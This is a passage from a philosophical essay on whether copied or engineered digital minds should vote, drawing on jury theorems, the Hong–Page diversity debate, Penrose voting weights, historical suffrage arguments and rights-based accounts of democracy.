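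This explains what is wrong with tampering with an existing voter, but its implications for a mind that was loyal from the start are less clear. Beth had values and a capacity to revise them, and the brainwashers bypassed that capacity. A newly built mind had no earlier values to override. It did not choose its starting dispositions, but neither do human infants, and a theory that requires a person to have chosen everything about herself would imply that nobody is autonomous. This is a problem for the possible reply that never having had a chance to form one's own values is worse than losing them.

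John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a test that avoids this problem. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it, provided that nothing had disabled her capacity to reflect. Whether a loyal mind passes may depend on how its maker secured the loyalty. If the mind merely began with a strong liking for the party, it can learn about its origins, reflect on them and decide whether to keep supporting the party. If the maker also made it unable to take criticism of the party seriously, its approval counts for little. This version of the historical view supports much the same policy as Schwitzgebel and Garza's, which is to leave a mind free to explore other values.

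Relying on history alone also creates a practical problem. Suppose one mind becomes a committed supporter over twenty years of argument and experience, and a maker builds another this morning in exactly the same state, including apparent memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask whether a being could lack full moral status because of a fact about its design that neither it nor anyone it meets could discover. They think only psychological and social properties matter directly, but they allow that past properties may count, so they need not treat the two supporters as alike in every way. Still, it would be strange if an election official had to admit one and turn away the other when no conversation with either could reveal the difference.

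Neither theory of autonomy tells us how much information a vote carries. A mind that wholeheartedly endorses its loyalty, and would have developed it without anyone's help, still casts a vote with a likelihood ratio of 1 if nothing could change it. On the other hand, a maker could engineer a mind with a strong desire to weigh the evidence fairly. The maker would have chosen the preference that governs its vote, yet the vote could be highly informative. (Whether an engineered preference is an interest that a vote should protect is a separate matter.)

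### People once said to have no will of their own

Lawmakers have denied some human beings the vote on the ground that they depended on others. In the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), William Blackstone defended the rule that only people with enough property could vote. He said its purpose was to exclude those so poor that they were thought to have "no will of their own". If they could vote, he argued, they would be tempted to sell their votes or give in to pressure, which would give a rich or cunning man more influence than was compatible with liberty. Blackstone added that if everyone were likely to vote freely, every member of the community should in principle have a vote, however poor.

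This is very close to the complaint about Robo-Elon, with tenants and servants instead of duplicates. Blackstone's worry about powerful men was reasonable, since British landlords did expect their tenants to vote with them. But his solution took the vote from the people being pressured and left it with those pressuring them. It also assumed that poverty was a good predictor of who would give in.

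James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, gave a different argument in his essay *Government* (1820). He thought that people needed the vote to protect their interests from those in power, so the law could deny it to anyone whose interests were "indisputably included" in those of others. He believed that children's interests were included in those of their parents, and almost all women's in those of their fathers or husbands. If he was right, women's votes would have added nothing that men's votes did not already express.

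William Thompson replied in 1825 with the *Appeal of One Half the Human Race*, crediting many of its ideas to his friend Anna Wheeler. Thompson and Wheeler pointed out that many women had no living father or husband. They denied that wives and adult daughters shared the interests of the men who had legal power over them. They also argued that even if two people's interests were identical, this would not justify denying one of them political rights. Nor would it show which of the two should lose them, since a wife could represent her husband as well as he could represent her. The last argument applies to any two voters who always agree, including copies.

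Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He objected to Mill's habit of deducing politics from the premise that everyone with power abuses it, though he was not a campaigner for women's votes. If the premise were true, husbands would abuse their power over wives, as Macaulay thought they had through most of history and still did in most of the world. If affection and custom could restrain husbands, they might restrain kings and aristocrats too. So Mill could not justifiably assume that men would look after women's interests while refusing to assume that rulers would look after their subjects'.

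The best-known test of Mill's assumption came much later, in Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), which used the fact that American states gave women the vote in different years. Miller found that legislators' voting changed soon after each suffrage law, and that local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, and the decline was confined to infectious diseases that better hygiene helps to prevent.

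If women had all voted as their husbands did, it would be hard to explain why so much changed. The evidence is observational, and social reform movements may have promoted both women's suffrage and public health. But the timing across states and the pattern of diseases are fairly persuasive evidence that politicians were responding to voters with different priorities. The result may also bear on the quality of decisions, since almost everyone agrees that fewer children should die.

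Minds with a pre-set loyalty would not necessarily surprise their makers in the same way, because nobody had designed American women to agree with their husbands. Mill was guessing about people whose votes he had never seen, and he belonged to the group that would keep its power if he was right. There could be much better evidence about a built mind. An investigator might read its design, or give different information to several copies of it and see whether any of them changed their vote. The history is still a reason to be suspicious of claims that other people lack independence until someone has produced evidence of that kind. It is also a reason to ask whether the same standard would exclude human partisans whose votes never change.

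### The secret ballot

The secret ballot solved Blackstone's problem without requiring anyone to lose the vote. British voters had previously had to declare their choices in public, so a landlord could find out how his tenants voted and evict those who defied him. Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, and Britain followed in 1872. A landlord could still make threats, but he could no longer check whether they had worked. In parts of the American South, however, the reform also served to exclude people who could not read, because voters had to mark printed ballots alone.

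There is good evidence that a secret ballot can help dependent voters vote more independently. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, studied Chile, which made its ballot effectively secret in 1958. Before then, right-wing parties allied with landowners did much better in places where many people depended on large landowners for work. After the reform, that difference disappeared. Those workers evidently had political preferences of their own but had been afraid to express them.

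Some digital minds might need the same protection. An owner who controls the hardware a mind runs on has more power over it than any landlord had over a tenant, since he could threaten to switch it off. A secret ballot for digital minds would also have to control who may inspect or copy them. Otherwise the owner could read the mind's memory of the vote afterwards, or copy the mind before election day and ask the copy how it was going to vote.

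Even complete secrecy would not change a pre-set loyalty. The secret ballot freed Chilean farm workers because the pressure on them came from someone else, and they would vote differently once he could not see their votes. A mind built to support the wall doesn't need that outside pressure, so it will vote for the wall in private too. The nearest equivalent to the secret ballot would be to protect the mind's ability to change its views, by forbidding makers to install loyalties that evidence cannot shift, or by giving minds that already have such loyalties a way to revise them. Some minds might examine their loyalty and keep it. Their votes would then be their own in the sense that matters for autonomy. Those votes would also carry some information if the minds would have abandoned the party had the evidence been different.

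## Do other epistemic arguments for democracy give copies a role?

In the jury theorem, voters choose between two options already drawn up for them. In other epistemic arguments for democracy, citizens may also think of better options or report problems that officials have missed. Copies whose votes add little might still be useful in these ways.

### Searching for a better plan

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a group looking for the best solution to a problem. Each member has a fixed way of searching. Given a solution to start from, she tries certain changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops when none does. Another member then starts where she stopped. The group stops only when no member can improve the solution.

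We can adapt a small example from Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). Suppose there are four possible drafts of a flood defence plan, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ana can turn the 25-point draft into the 50-point one, and the 75-point draft into the 100-point one, but she can't improve the 50-point draft. Ben can turn the 50-point draft into the 75-point one but can't improve any of the others. If they are equally likely to start from any draft, Ana alone ends up with 75 points on average and Ben with about 69. Together they always reach 100, because each can continue where the other gets stuck. A million copies of Ana would still average 75, because none of them could improve the 50-point draft.

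Hong and Page ran a larger version on a computer. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value. In one typical run, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best searchers, taking turns, scored 93.2, but ten random searchers scored 94.7. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in similar places. Ten copies of the best searcher would have scored only 87.3, because each copy would try the same three steps that had just failed. That is much lower than the random group's score, although no searcher in that group was better than the one copied.

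Hong and Page also prove a theorem which assumes that no searcher always finds the best solution, that someone can improve on any other solution, and that one searcher is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a still larger pool. In the version they prove, the group of best performers consists entirely of identical copies of the best searcher. They explain that this happens only because they keep the number of solutions finite, and that in a more general version the best performers are merely similar.

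### Does variety justify rule by the many?

Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that the collective intelligence of a democracy depends more on cognitive diversity, the variety of ways its citizens think about problems, than on each citizen's ability. She relies heavily on Hong and Page's results. In a later statement of the argument, which Romaniega quotes, she adds that because nobody can predict which problems a society will face, the society can't select in advance the people whose ways of thinking it will need, so it does best to include everyone.

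In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem is false as stated because it doesn't account for ties between equally good solutions. Once corrected, she argues, it does little more than restate its assumptions, which guarantee that the whole group always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails. In her example, there are six searchers, and the theorem compares fifty random picks from them, with repeats allowed, to the fifty best of 10,000 such picks. The random group will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty will almost certainly be copies of the best searcher. The comparison therefore requires many copies of each searcher, which an employer choosing among real job applicants doesn't have.

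Thompson also objects that the computer experiment shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. When she chose groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group.

Kuehn replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are wrong, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, though he thinks her point about randomness is valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues answer that point well in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different. When Grim and colleagues instead chose groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, these groups did significantly better than random ones.

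But Grim and colleagues also found that varied groups do not always do better. In Hong and Page's experiment, the values were so random that doing well on one problem gave a searcher no advantage on the next. The best performers were therefore lucky rather than expert. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, some methods worked well on many problems, and groups of the best performers often beat random groups. Random groups regained the advantage when the set of possible methods was larger. These results show at most that similar searchers sometimes do worse than varied ones because they get stuck in the same places, and we can learn little from them about how often this happens in politics.

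The theorem assumes that copies are useless as problem-solvers, so it doesn't show that they are. Thompson calls this assumption artificial. She says ten copies of an algorithm for painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, but ten people probably wouldn't. Romaniega thinks it more realistic to assume that a copy might make further progress by spending more time on the problem, or that several copies might divide the work. He imagines summoning either one or a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a very hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other ninety-nine would add nothing, which is hard to believe.

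Whether more copies help therefore depends on why the search has stalled. Suppose the town lacks a good flood defence because nobody has had time to study forty possible sites. A thousand copies of one engineer could study them all in a week. But if the search has stalled because the engineer thinks only of walls, the copies will do the same and propose a wall for every site.

Landemore's argument gives the town little reason to want exact copies as voters. In the draft paper *Democratic Reason*, she says that including more people makes a group smarter to the extent that it increases cognitive diversity. A second exact copy adds no new way of thinking. Uncertainty about future problems doesn't strengthen the case for including the second copy either, because whatever the problem turns out to be, its approach will be useful only if the first copy's is.

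Extra copies do no harm in Hong and Page's model, because everyone wants the same thing and recognizes an improvement on sight, so nobody can outvote a better solution. But Landemore's democracy combines deliberation with majority rule, so a thousand copies who fail to see the merits of the marsh can defeat it. Weymark shows in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) that the theorem cannot apply to a choice between two options. The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the best option, which with only two options means that every searcher gets stuck at the worse one. That contradicts its other assumption, that some searcher can improve on the worse option. If Hong and Page's work supports including varied people, it supports including them when a town decides which plans to put on the ballot.

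### Reports from different places

Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) offers a more promising role for copies. Anderson prefers an account based on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey to the jury theorem and Hong and Page's theorem. On this account, democracy is a way for a society to run experiments on itself. Citizens in different social positions know different things about its problems and pool what they know through discussion. After the government adopts a policy, they find out how it affects them and use elections and protests to demand changes. Dewey thought the person wearing a shoe knew best where it pinched, even if an expert shoemaker might know best how to fix it.

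Anderson illustrates this with community forestry groups in India and Nepal, many of which excluded women in practice. Women gathered most of the firewood and fodder, so they knew things about the forest that the men did not. Groups that ignored them made rules that were hard to live with and that people often broke. Excluding the women made the groups less well informed, even if the women were no cleverer than the men and reasoned in the same way.

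Copies can occupy different positions too. Suppose three copies of one woman take jobs in a hospital, a port and a school, and the town proposes a budget that would pay for a sea wall by ending the night bus. The hospital copy learns that nurses who finish at midnight would have no way home. The port copy learns that half the early shift arrives on that bus. The school copy learns that nobody there uses the bus, and that the wall would stop the playground from flooding. Before they took these jobs, all three would have given the same opinion of the budget, but now each knows something the others could not have worked out by thinking harder.

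To see how much this helps, suppose the budget is a mistake if it makes at least two of the three workplaces worse off. Each workplace is equally likely to be better or worse off, independently of the others. Each copy judges the effect on her own workplace correctly 90% of the time and votes on that judgment, and the copies' errors are independent.

| Copies voting | Majority is right |
|---|---|
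| One, in the hospital | 70% |
| Three, all in the hospital | 74% |
| Any number, all in the hospital | at most 75% |
| Three, one in each workplace | 86% |
| 303, with 101 in each workplace | nearly 100% |

In this example, three copies in different workplaces do better than a million in the same one. They can exceed the limit that shared errors placed on accuracy in earlier examples because each judges a different fact. But the example assumes that the copies misjudge their workplaces for separate reasons. If the original woman never took complaints about night work seriously, the hospital copy and the port copy may both overlook the harm it does.

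The result also depends on where the copies work. If 900 out of 1,000 are in the hospital and 50 are in each of the other places, the hospital copies determine the majority, which is right 75% of the time. An employer who decides where copies work therefore decides which part of the town has the most votes. The copies also need to keep what they learn. If their employer restores them to their original state every evening, they will have no experience to report.

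Anderson's account suggests that it would be risky for the town to collect these reports with a survey and let somebody else vote. Officials may ask the wrong questions, or ignore unwelcome answers, if the people answering can't vote them out. This supports giving some political power to copies in every position, but it doesn't show that a hundred copies on the same hospital ward need a hundred votes to get officials to listen to their report. It doesn't show this for a hundred human nurses on that ward either, so as far as this account goes, the number of votes need not match the number of persons in either case.

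### What copies could learn from one another

The hospital copies could outvote the port copy, but she might change their minds by showing them the shift records. Discussion can also correct a mistake that most of the copies have made, such as misreading a column in the budget, if one of them notices it and can point to the page.

Copies should find such discussions easy. Hong and Page say that people who represent a problem in nearly the same way can communicate easily, even if they use different methods to solve it. People who represent it very differently may not understand one another's solutions, so Hong and Page suggest that firms may want employees who see problems alike but use a variety of methods. Copies of one engineer who had each trained in a different technique might fit this description.

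Similarity can also hurt group decisions. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked small groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. Each member knew only some of the facts, and the best candidate looked best only to someone who knew all the facts. The groups usually failed to choose that candidate, apparently because they talked mostly about what everyone already knew. Copies have even more in common, so they would benefit from starting a meeting by reporting what each has experienced since they parted.

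Discussion is least likely to correct the habits that the copies inherited. If the original woman distrusted fishermen, no copy will object when another dismisses what a fisherman said about the tides. Discussion may even make the copies more confident. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein 2002) describes how like-minded people tend to adopt more extreme versions of their views after talking to each other, partly because they hear many arguments for one side and few for the other. The copies could assign some among them to argue for the marsh, which would bring out arguments the woman could have thought of but had no reason to look for, though not arguments she couldn't have imagined.

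For those, the copies need to talk to someone else, whose good argument could persuade most of them at once.

### Would Estlund allow copies less say?

David Estlund calls his theory of democracy epistemic proceduralism. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks why a society shouldn't make its decisions by tossing a coin. A coin toss would be perfectly fair, so fairness alone cannot explain why people should obey the result of an election. Estlund answers that democratic procedures tend to do better than chance, especially at avoiding disasters such as war and famine. The case for this must also be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which are, roughly, those reasonable enough to count. A procedure has authority if it is the best, or nearly the best, of those that everyone with a qualified point of view could accept.

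Estlund bases his case against rule by the wise on the need for acceptability. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. To anyone who claims it does, he would reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund objects that the educated may, as a group, have biases connected with their class, race or sex that could cancel the benefits of their education. If critics can reasonably suspect this, even without proof, Mill's scheme is not acceptable to all qualified points of view.

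Unlike Mill's scheme, a law that gave copies less say because they add little knowledge need not imply that copies are less wise than anyone else. Even the best-informed voter would be redundant if her exact duplicate had already voted. But the law would still give some persons less power than others because of what they supposedly know, and a copy could reasonably object. The port copy could say that she knows things her original does not. She could also ask how officials had measured her redundancy, since contested political questions have no agreed answers to check against. If copies did most of the night work, she could add that the law would make the electorate less likely to notice problems with it. An exact copy made yesterday could not make most of these objections, but she could point out that human voters who always follow their pastor keep their full votes.

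The other residents might direct Estlund's question at the copies. If a thousand copies of one woman decide every close election, what makes her boss? If the copies are persons, she is not the boss, because she has one vote, like each of them, and they prevail for the same reason that any majority does. The question is much harder to answer if she, or a company that made the copies, controls how they vote. One person or firm then does rule, and the residents can reasonably refuse to accept it.

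Estlund's other condition, that the procedure do better than chance, is easier to meet. An electorate that follows a copied woman who is right 55% of the time still does slightly better than a coin toss. A large enough bloc of completely loyal minds, however, can make an electorate no more accurate than a coin toss. If this happened on most important questions, elections would lose their authority on Estlund's view, and the society would have to respond. It could forbid companies to build such minds, which would not require any existing citizen to accept a smaller vote than her neighbours. Estlund's theory therefore gives more support to regulating the creation of voters than to reducing the say of copies who already exist.

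## What if votes express interests rather than judgments?

Jury theorems and models of problem-solving treat voting as a search for the right answer. On another account, voters report what would benefit them, and the result shows which option would benefit more people. If the thousand copies with homes by the harbour vote for the wall to keep their homes dry, their votes are identical, but each represents a different house. If the town ignored the duplicates, it would undercount the houses at risk.

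This holds only if each copy has interests of her own. Copies of the AI that wants a harbour built might never use it themselves. Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about humans in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). People who don't swim may still want the town to build a swimming pool because they admire athletes, and he argued that counting their preferences along with the swimmers' own counts the swimmers' benefit twice. Copies can also share a single loss. If Shriya-1 and Shriya-2 have one bank account, a $1,000 tax on it costs them $1,000 between them, not $1,000 each. But married couples with joint accounts are in the same position, and each spouse still has a vote.

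### The weight of a united group

There is a well-developed theory of how many votes a delegate should have when voting on behalf of a group, as ministers do for their countries in the Council of the European Union. It began with Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who wrote about the new United Nations in 1946. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), Penrose measured the power of a vote by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This excess equals half the chance that the vote is decisive.

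If everyone else votes at random, as Penrose assumed, one vote in a nation of 10,000 voters is decisive about 0.8% of the time. In a nation four times as large, it is decisive about half as often. To make up for this, he proposed making each nation's voting power in a world assembly proportional to the square root of its number of voters.

Penrose wanted citizens of large and small nations to have equal power. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look instead for the weights that would produce the greatest total benefit. They find that a delegate's weight should equal the expected surplus of support for his vote in his country, meaning the number of people who agree with it minus the number who disagree. If 62% of a country wants a proposal and 38% doesn't, the surplus is 24% of its population. This result assumes that preferences in different countries are independent.

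When delegates follow the majority at home, the expected surplus is the average margin by which the majority wins. If $N$ people each decide as if by tossing a fair coin, that margin is about $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$, which follows from a proof in Kirsch's *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (2007). For 10,000 voters, the margin is about 80, compared with 10,000 if they all agree.

| Size of group | Average margin if voters are independent | Margin if all agree |
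|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 1,000,000 |

A group's weight should therefore grow with the square root of its size if its members are independent, and in proportion to its size if they always agree. A delegate for a thousand independent voters should have about 25 votes, while a delegate for a thousand copies with identical interests should have a thousand.

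Barberà and Jackson give an example with three countries, two with one inhabitant each and one with three. If all five people are independent, the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, so any two countries can outvote the third. Giving the largest country three votes would let it decide everything, even when two of its people wanted something the other three people in the union opposed. If each person counts as +1 when she gets her way and −1 when she doesn't, the total averages 1.75 with the best weights and 1.5 with weights proportional to population. But if the three people in the largest country always agree, their country should have three votes and decide every question. The total then averages 3, compared with 2.5 if each country had one vote.

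Most real groups lie between these extremes. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of equal-sized blocs, such as farmers or union members, whose members always want the same thing. If blocs are the same size in every country, larger countries have more of them, and a country's voting weight should grow roughly with the square root of its population. If every country has the same number of blocs, weights should be proportional to population. The European Union's Nice Treaty of 2000 used weights close to the first pattern, and a draft constitution of 2003 proposed the second. Which would have produced more benefit depends on how alike the citizens of each country were, which Barberà and Jackson leave to further research.

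Copies fit this model unusually well, because each original and her copies could form one bloc. Suppose a district's 10,000 residents are 100 independent people and 99 copies of each, and the copies still share their original's interests. The average margin is then about 800 votes, ten times as large as for 10,000 independent residents.

### Shared interests and shared errors

Even a slight correlation can greatly increase a group's weight. In one of Kirsch's models, a "collective bias", which could come from a church or a common economic interest, tilts everyone towards or against a proposal. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 55% chance of supporting a proposal when the bias is towards it and a 45% chance when the bias is against it, and each case is equally common. The correlation between any two people's votes is only 0.01, but the average margin is about 1,000 votes, compared with about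 80 if they voted independently.

If the votes were judgments and their errors had a correlation of 0.01, those 10,000 votes would count as only about 99 independent ones. When votes express interests, the same correlation can multiply a group's weight by more than twelve.

Both results come from the same formula. Score each vote +1 or −1, with the two equally likely. The variance of the difference between the two sides is

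$$N\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

We also divide $N$ by the expression in brackets to find the effective number of votes. If votes are estimates of which option is better, a large margin may just reflect a large shared mistake. If votes report benefits, the margin is what the town wants to know. Correlation makes it larger because more people gain or lose together, and there is no reason to correct for that. Similarly, someone who receives identical bills from a thousand different people owes money to all of them.

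None of this means copies should get extra votes. The weights are for delegates, and if each copy casts its own vote, ordinary counting already includes every beneficiary. Barberà and Jackson describe direct democracy as the most efficient case in their model. But the argument does count against making Robo-Elon and his duplicates share one vote, because that rule would treat a million beneficiaries as one.

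However, people can be wrong about their own interests. Suppose the wall would actually trap floodwater around the harbour houses, and the copies all overlook this because their original knew little about drainage. The election would then record a thousand benefits that don't exist. Independent neighbours would probably share fewer such mistakes. Correlated errors about interests are therefore as damaging here as correlated errors are in the jury theorem, even though correlated interests are harmless in themselves.

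### Do duplicate experiences count twice?

It is unclear whether two copies in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once, even though the additional experience feels the same. Bostrom had defended this view in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). One of his arguments concerns a universe so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere. If identical experiences counted only once, hurting someone in such a universe would add no pain to it, which is hard to believe.

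On the opposite view, two copies who suffer in exactly the same way share a single instance of suffering, just as two printings of a novel are still one novel. If that is right, counting both copies' votes gives that suffering too much weight.

But the opposite view would affect very few voters. It would count both a copy whose cellar floods and a copy whose kitchen floods, because their experiences differ. Two exact duplicates would also stop being duplicates as soon as one looked out of a different window, and it would be strange if that entitled her to a vote. The dispute matters most for copies that run in step on identical inputs, which are also the least likely to lead separate lives.

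Counting experiences could also justify giving some minds more than one vote. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we should measure how much a fast digital mind gains from living longer by the time it experiences, not by clock time. If votes were proportional to the amount of experience at stake, a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain might claim a thousand votes on next year's budget. Barberà and Jackson's general formula similarly gives more weight to people who care more about an issue. When they apply it, though, they count everyone's gain or loss as one unit, which they defend both as practical and as a form of equal treatment. An ordinary election also counts everyone's gain or loss as one unit. An interest in the outcome may entitle a copy to a vote, but explaining why she should have exactly one requires a further commitment to equality.

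### Interests made to order

Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. A mind that cared only about the fourteen stars would have nothing at stake in an election, since no government could make much difference to them. The danger is that somebody could design preferences with a vote in mind. Suppose the wall contractor builds a thousand minds who will be miserable without a sea wall. If the town chooses the marsh, it will have a thousand miserable residents. On the interests account, the town seems to have as much reason to count their votes as those of people whose houses might flood.

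One might object that these manufactured preferences are not real interests, even setting aside whether they are autonomous. Some theories of well-being disregard malicious preferences, and some disregard unreasonable ones, such as an obsessive wish to count all the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a preference only if its holder approves of having it, or if it affects her feelings and behaviour in the right way, for example by making her smile or feel stressed. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet these last two requirements. A love of sea walls is not malicious, nor is it obviously less reasonable than a love of cathedrals.

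The contractor would gain no votes by making his minds want the wall twice as much, since each would still have only one. To double his votes, he would have to make twice as many minds. Shulman and Bostrom object that more elaborate methods that also give everyone's preferences equal say could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. An election can exclude thermostats by restricting who may vote, but it can't exclude a large number of complex minds in the same way.

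A better response is to consider what the contractor does before the minds exist. If he never builds them, nobody will suffer for lack of a wall or be left wanting one. Once they exist, their misery matters as much as anyone's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that we should prefer to create minds whose combined preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, so that an arrangement acceptable to nearly everyone remains possible. They would give this more weight for minds with more power or higher moral status. A law along these lines could stop the contractor, so the town would not have to decide afterwards whose misery to ignore.

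### Majorities that never change

Genuine interests can also produce unfair results if the same people always share them. Suppose the town has 1,000 copies, who agree about everything, and 900 other residents. The copies win every vote. A resident who agrees with them half the time will be on the winning side half the time, but his vote never changes the result, so his power by Penrose's measure is zero. A bloc can have nearly this much control without a majority. If 10,000 other people voted at random, 200 copies would win about 98% of the time.

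Choosing weights that maximize total benefit does not prevent this. Barberà and Jackson consider a union of three countries, two of which have one bloc each. If the third has five blocs of the same size, the two small countries can still outvote it together under these weights. If it has seven, its weight exceeds that of the other two combined, and their votes never change the result. Their inhabitants then do no better than if each question were decided by a coin toss.

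Kirsch shows that weights proportional to population fit strongly correlated groups better than the square-root rule does. He still recommends the square-root rule for constitutions, partly because constitutions are meant to last, while the correlations among a country's voters can change within a few years. He also thinks it is more important to protect small countries from large ones than to protect large countries from small ones.

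People sometimes fear voting blocs that never form. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, worried that each state's representatives would always vote together and that the large states would combine against the small ones. As Felsenthal and Machover recount, party, region and economic interest divided American politicians much more than which state they came from. Copies with different lives might also side with other voters against each other. The copy who works in the hospital might join human nurses in voting to save the night bus, against copies who never use it.

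Other interests might unite digital minds for much longer. Suppose the town has to ration electricity. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds. Humans could lose every vote on rationing, and the count of beneficiaries would be accurate each time.

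Thomas Christiano discusses groups in this position, which he calls persistent minorities, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). A persistent minority always loses because the majority votes as a bloc, as can happen to an indigenous people within a larger society. The majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but by standards the minority rejects. Christiano argues that such a minority never gets to shape the society it lives in, and that this publicly treats its members as inferiors. He concludes that democratic decisions then lose some of their authority over the minority, and that a society should design its institutions to prevent this.

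Those institutions can depart from simple majority rule without taking away anyone's vote. In Belgium, for example, certain laws need a majority among both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament. The flood-defence town could similarly require a majority among both its human and its digital residents for any change in how it rations electricity. Such a rule could also protect copies in a town where a large human majority always voted against them. But a veto protects the existing arrangement, so it helps a minority only if that arrangement is tolerable.

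### Voters with mixed motives

Even if votes should express voters' interests, some people vote for what they think is best for everyone. Lovett notes that political scientists have studied voters' motives extensively, while political theorists have said little about them. An exception is Jonathan Wolff's *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994), which shows how an election can go wrong when voters' motives differ.

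In Wolff's example, as Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarizes it, option A would benefit 40% of voters and option B the other 60%. In each group, 80% believe that B is best for everyone and 20% believe that A is. The voters who would benefit from A vote for their own interests, while the rest vote for what they think is the common good. Option A therefore gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second's, or 52% of the total (40% + 0.2 × 60%). It wins even though it would benefit only a minority and only 20% of voters believe it is best for everyone.

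A bloc of copies could easily produce this result. Suppose the thousand copies vote for the wall to save their own houses, although they all believe, as their original did, that the marsh would be better for the town as a whole. The other 2,000 residents would benefit more from the marsh, but they vote for what they think is best for the town, and 600 of them think that is the wall. The wall wins by 1,600 votes to 1,400. The marsh would have won by 2,000 to 1,000 if everyone had voted for their own interests, and by 2,400 to 600 if everyone had voted for what they thought was best for the town.

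A theorist could stipulate that votes count as judgments or as reports of interests. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), a doctoral dissertation, holds that every theory of democracy needs some such interpretation, which is different from describing how people actually vote or telling them how they should. But under any interpretation, the wall's 1,600 votes measure neither the number of people it would benefit nor the number who think it best for the town. An official who sees only the ballots also can't tell whether the copies' thousand votes repeat one opinion about the coast or report a thousand houses at risk, so she can't tell whether their agreement is a reason to discount them.

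## Do rights-based accounts require counting every copy's vote?

The official only has to find out why the copies agree if a vote's value depends on the information it provides. A rights-based account of democracy justifies equal votes by what a society owes to persons as equals, regardless of how good the resulting decisions are. On such an account, if each copy is a person, she has the same claim to a vote whether or not she agrees with her original. Jeremy Waldron, Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny have defended accounts of this kind for different reasons.

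### Three arguments for an equal vote

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron describes people who need to act together although they disagree about what justice requires. Majority decision gives every person's view the same weight, which Waldron calls "a way of respecting persons" in a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002). Following Thomas Hobbes and letting one person decide for everybody would settle the matter but give no weight to what the others think.

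People who are wrong are owed this respect too. Estlund points out that Waldron assumes political authority must in principle be justifiable to each person it binds, including many who are mistaken. A voter can therefore have a claim to have her vote counted even if it does not improve the decision.

Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls public equality. People tend to notice what helps people like themselves, and they can sincerely mistake a policy that suits them for one that is good for everybody. If a few people made all the decisions, the rest would have reason to suspect that their interests were getting less attention, even if the few meant well. Each person can see that she has an equal vote. Christiano writes that democracy "realizes public equality in collective decision-making"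 (quoted in Waldron 2014, *Five to Four*).

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) sets aside several familiar justifications of democracy, including that it gives people what they want and makes them self-governing. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that much of our political thinking rests on a claim not to be anyone's inferior. One person can stand above another by having more power or authority over her, or by receiving more regard than she does. A government has power over everyone who lives under it, so whoever controls it could stand above everyone else. If everyone under the government has an equal opportunity to influence its decisions, no individual stands above the others in this way.

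*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal political power is at best contingently connected to social inequality, and is not itself a form of it. A copy without a vote might still have colleagues and neighbours who treat her as an equal in every other way. Seventeen-year-olds and foreign residents are often in this position. But the seventeen-year-old will soon be able to vote, and many foreign residents can vote in another country or apply for citizenship. A copy who could never vote anywhere would have a stronger complaint. Even if Kolodny is wrong about the connection between political power and social equality, Waldron's and Christiano's arguments would still apply to her.

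### Voters who always agree

Identical twins who have never disagreed about politics have two votes, and party loyalists and members of a congregation who follow their pastor each have a full vote. On these three accounts, they are all entitled to those votes as a matter of principle, and not merely because discounting them would be impractical.

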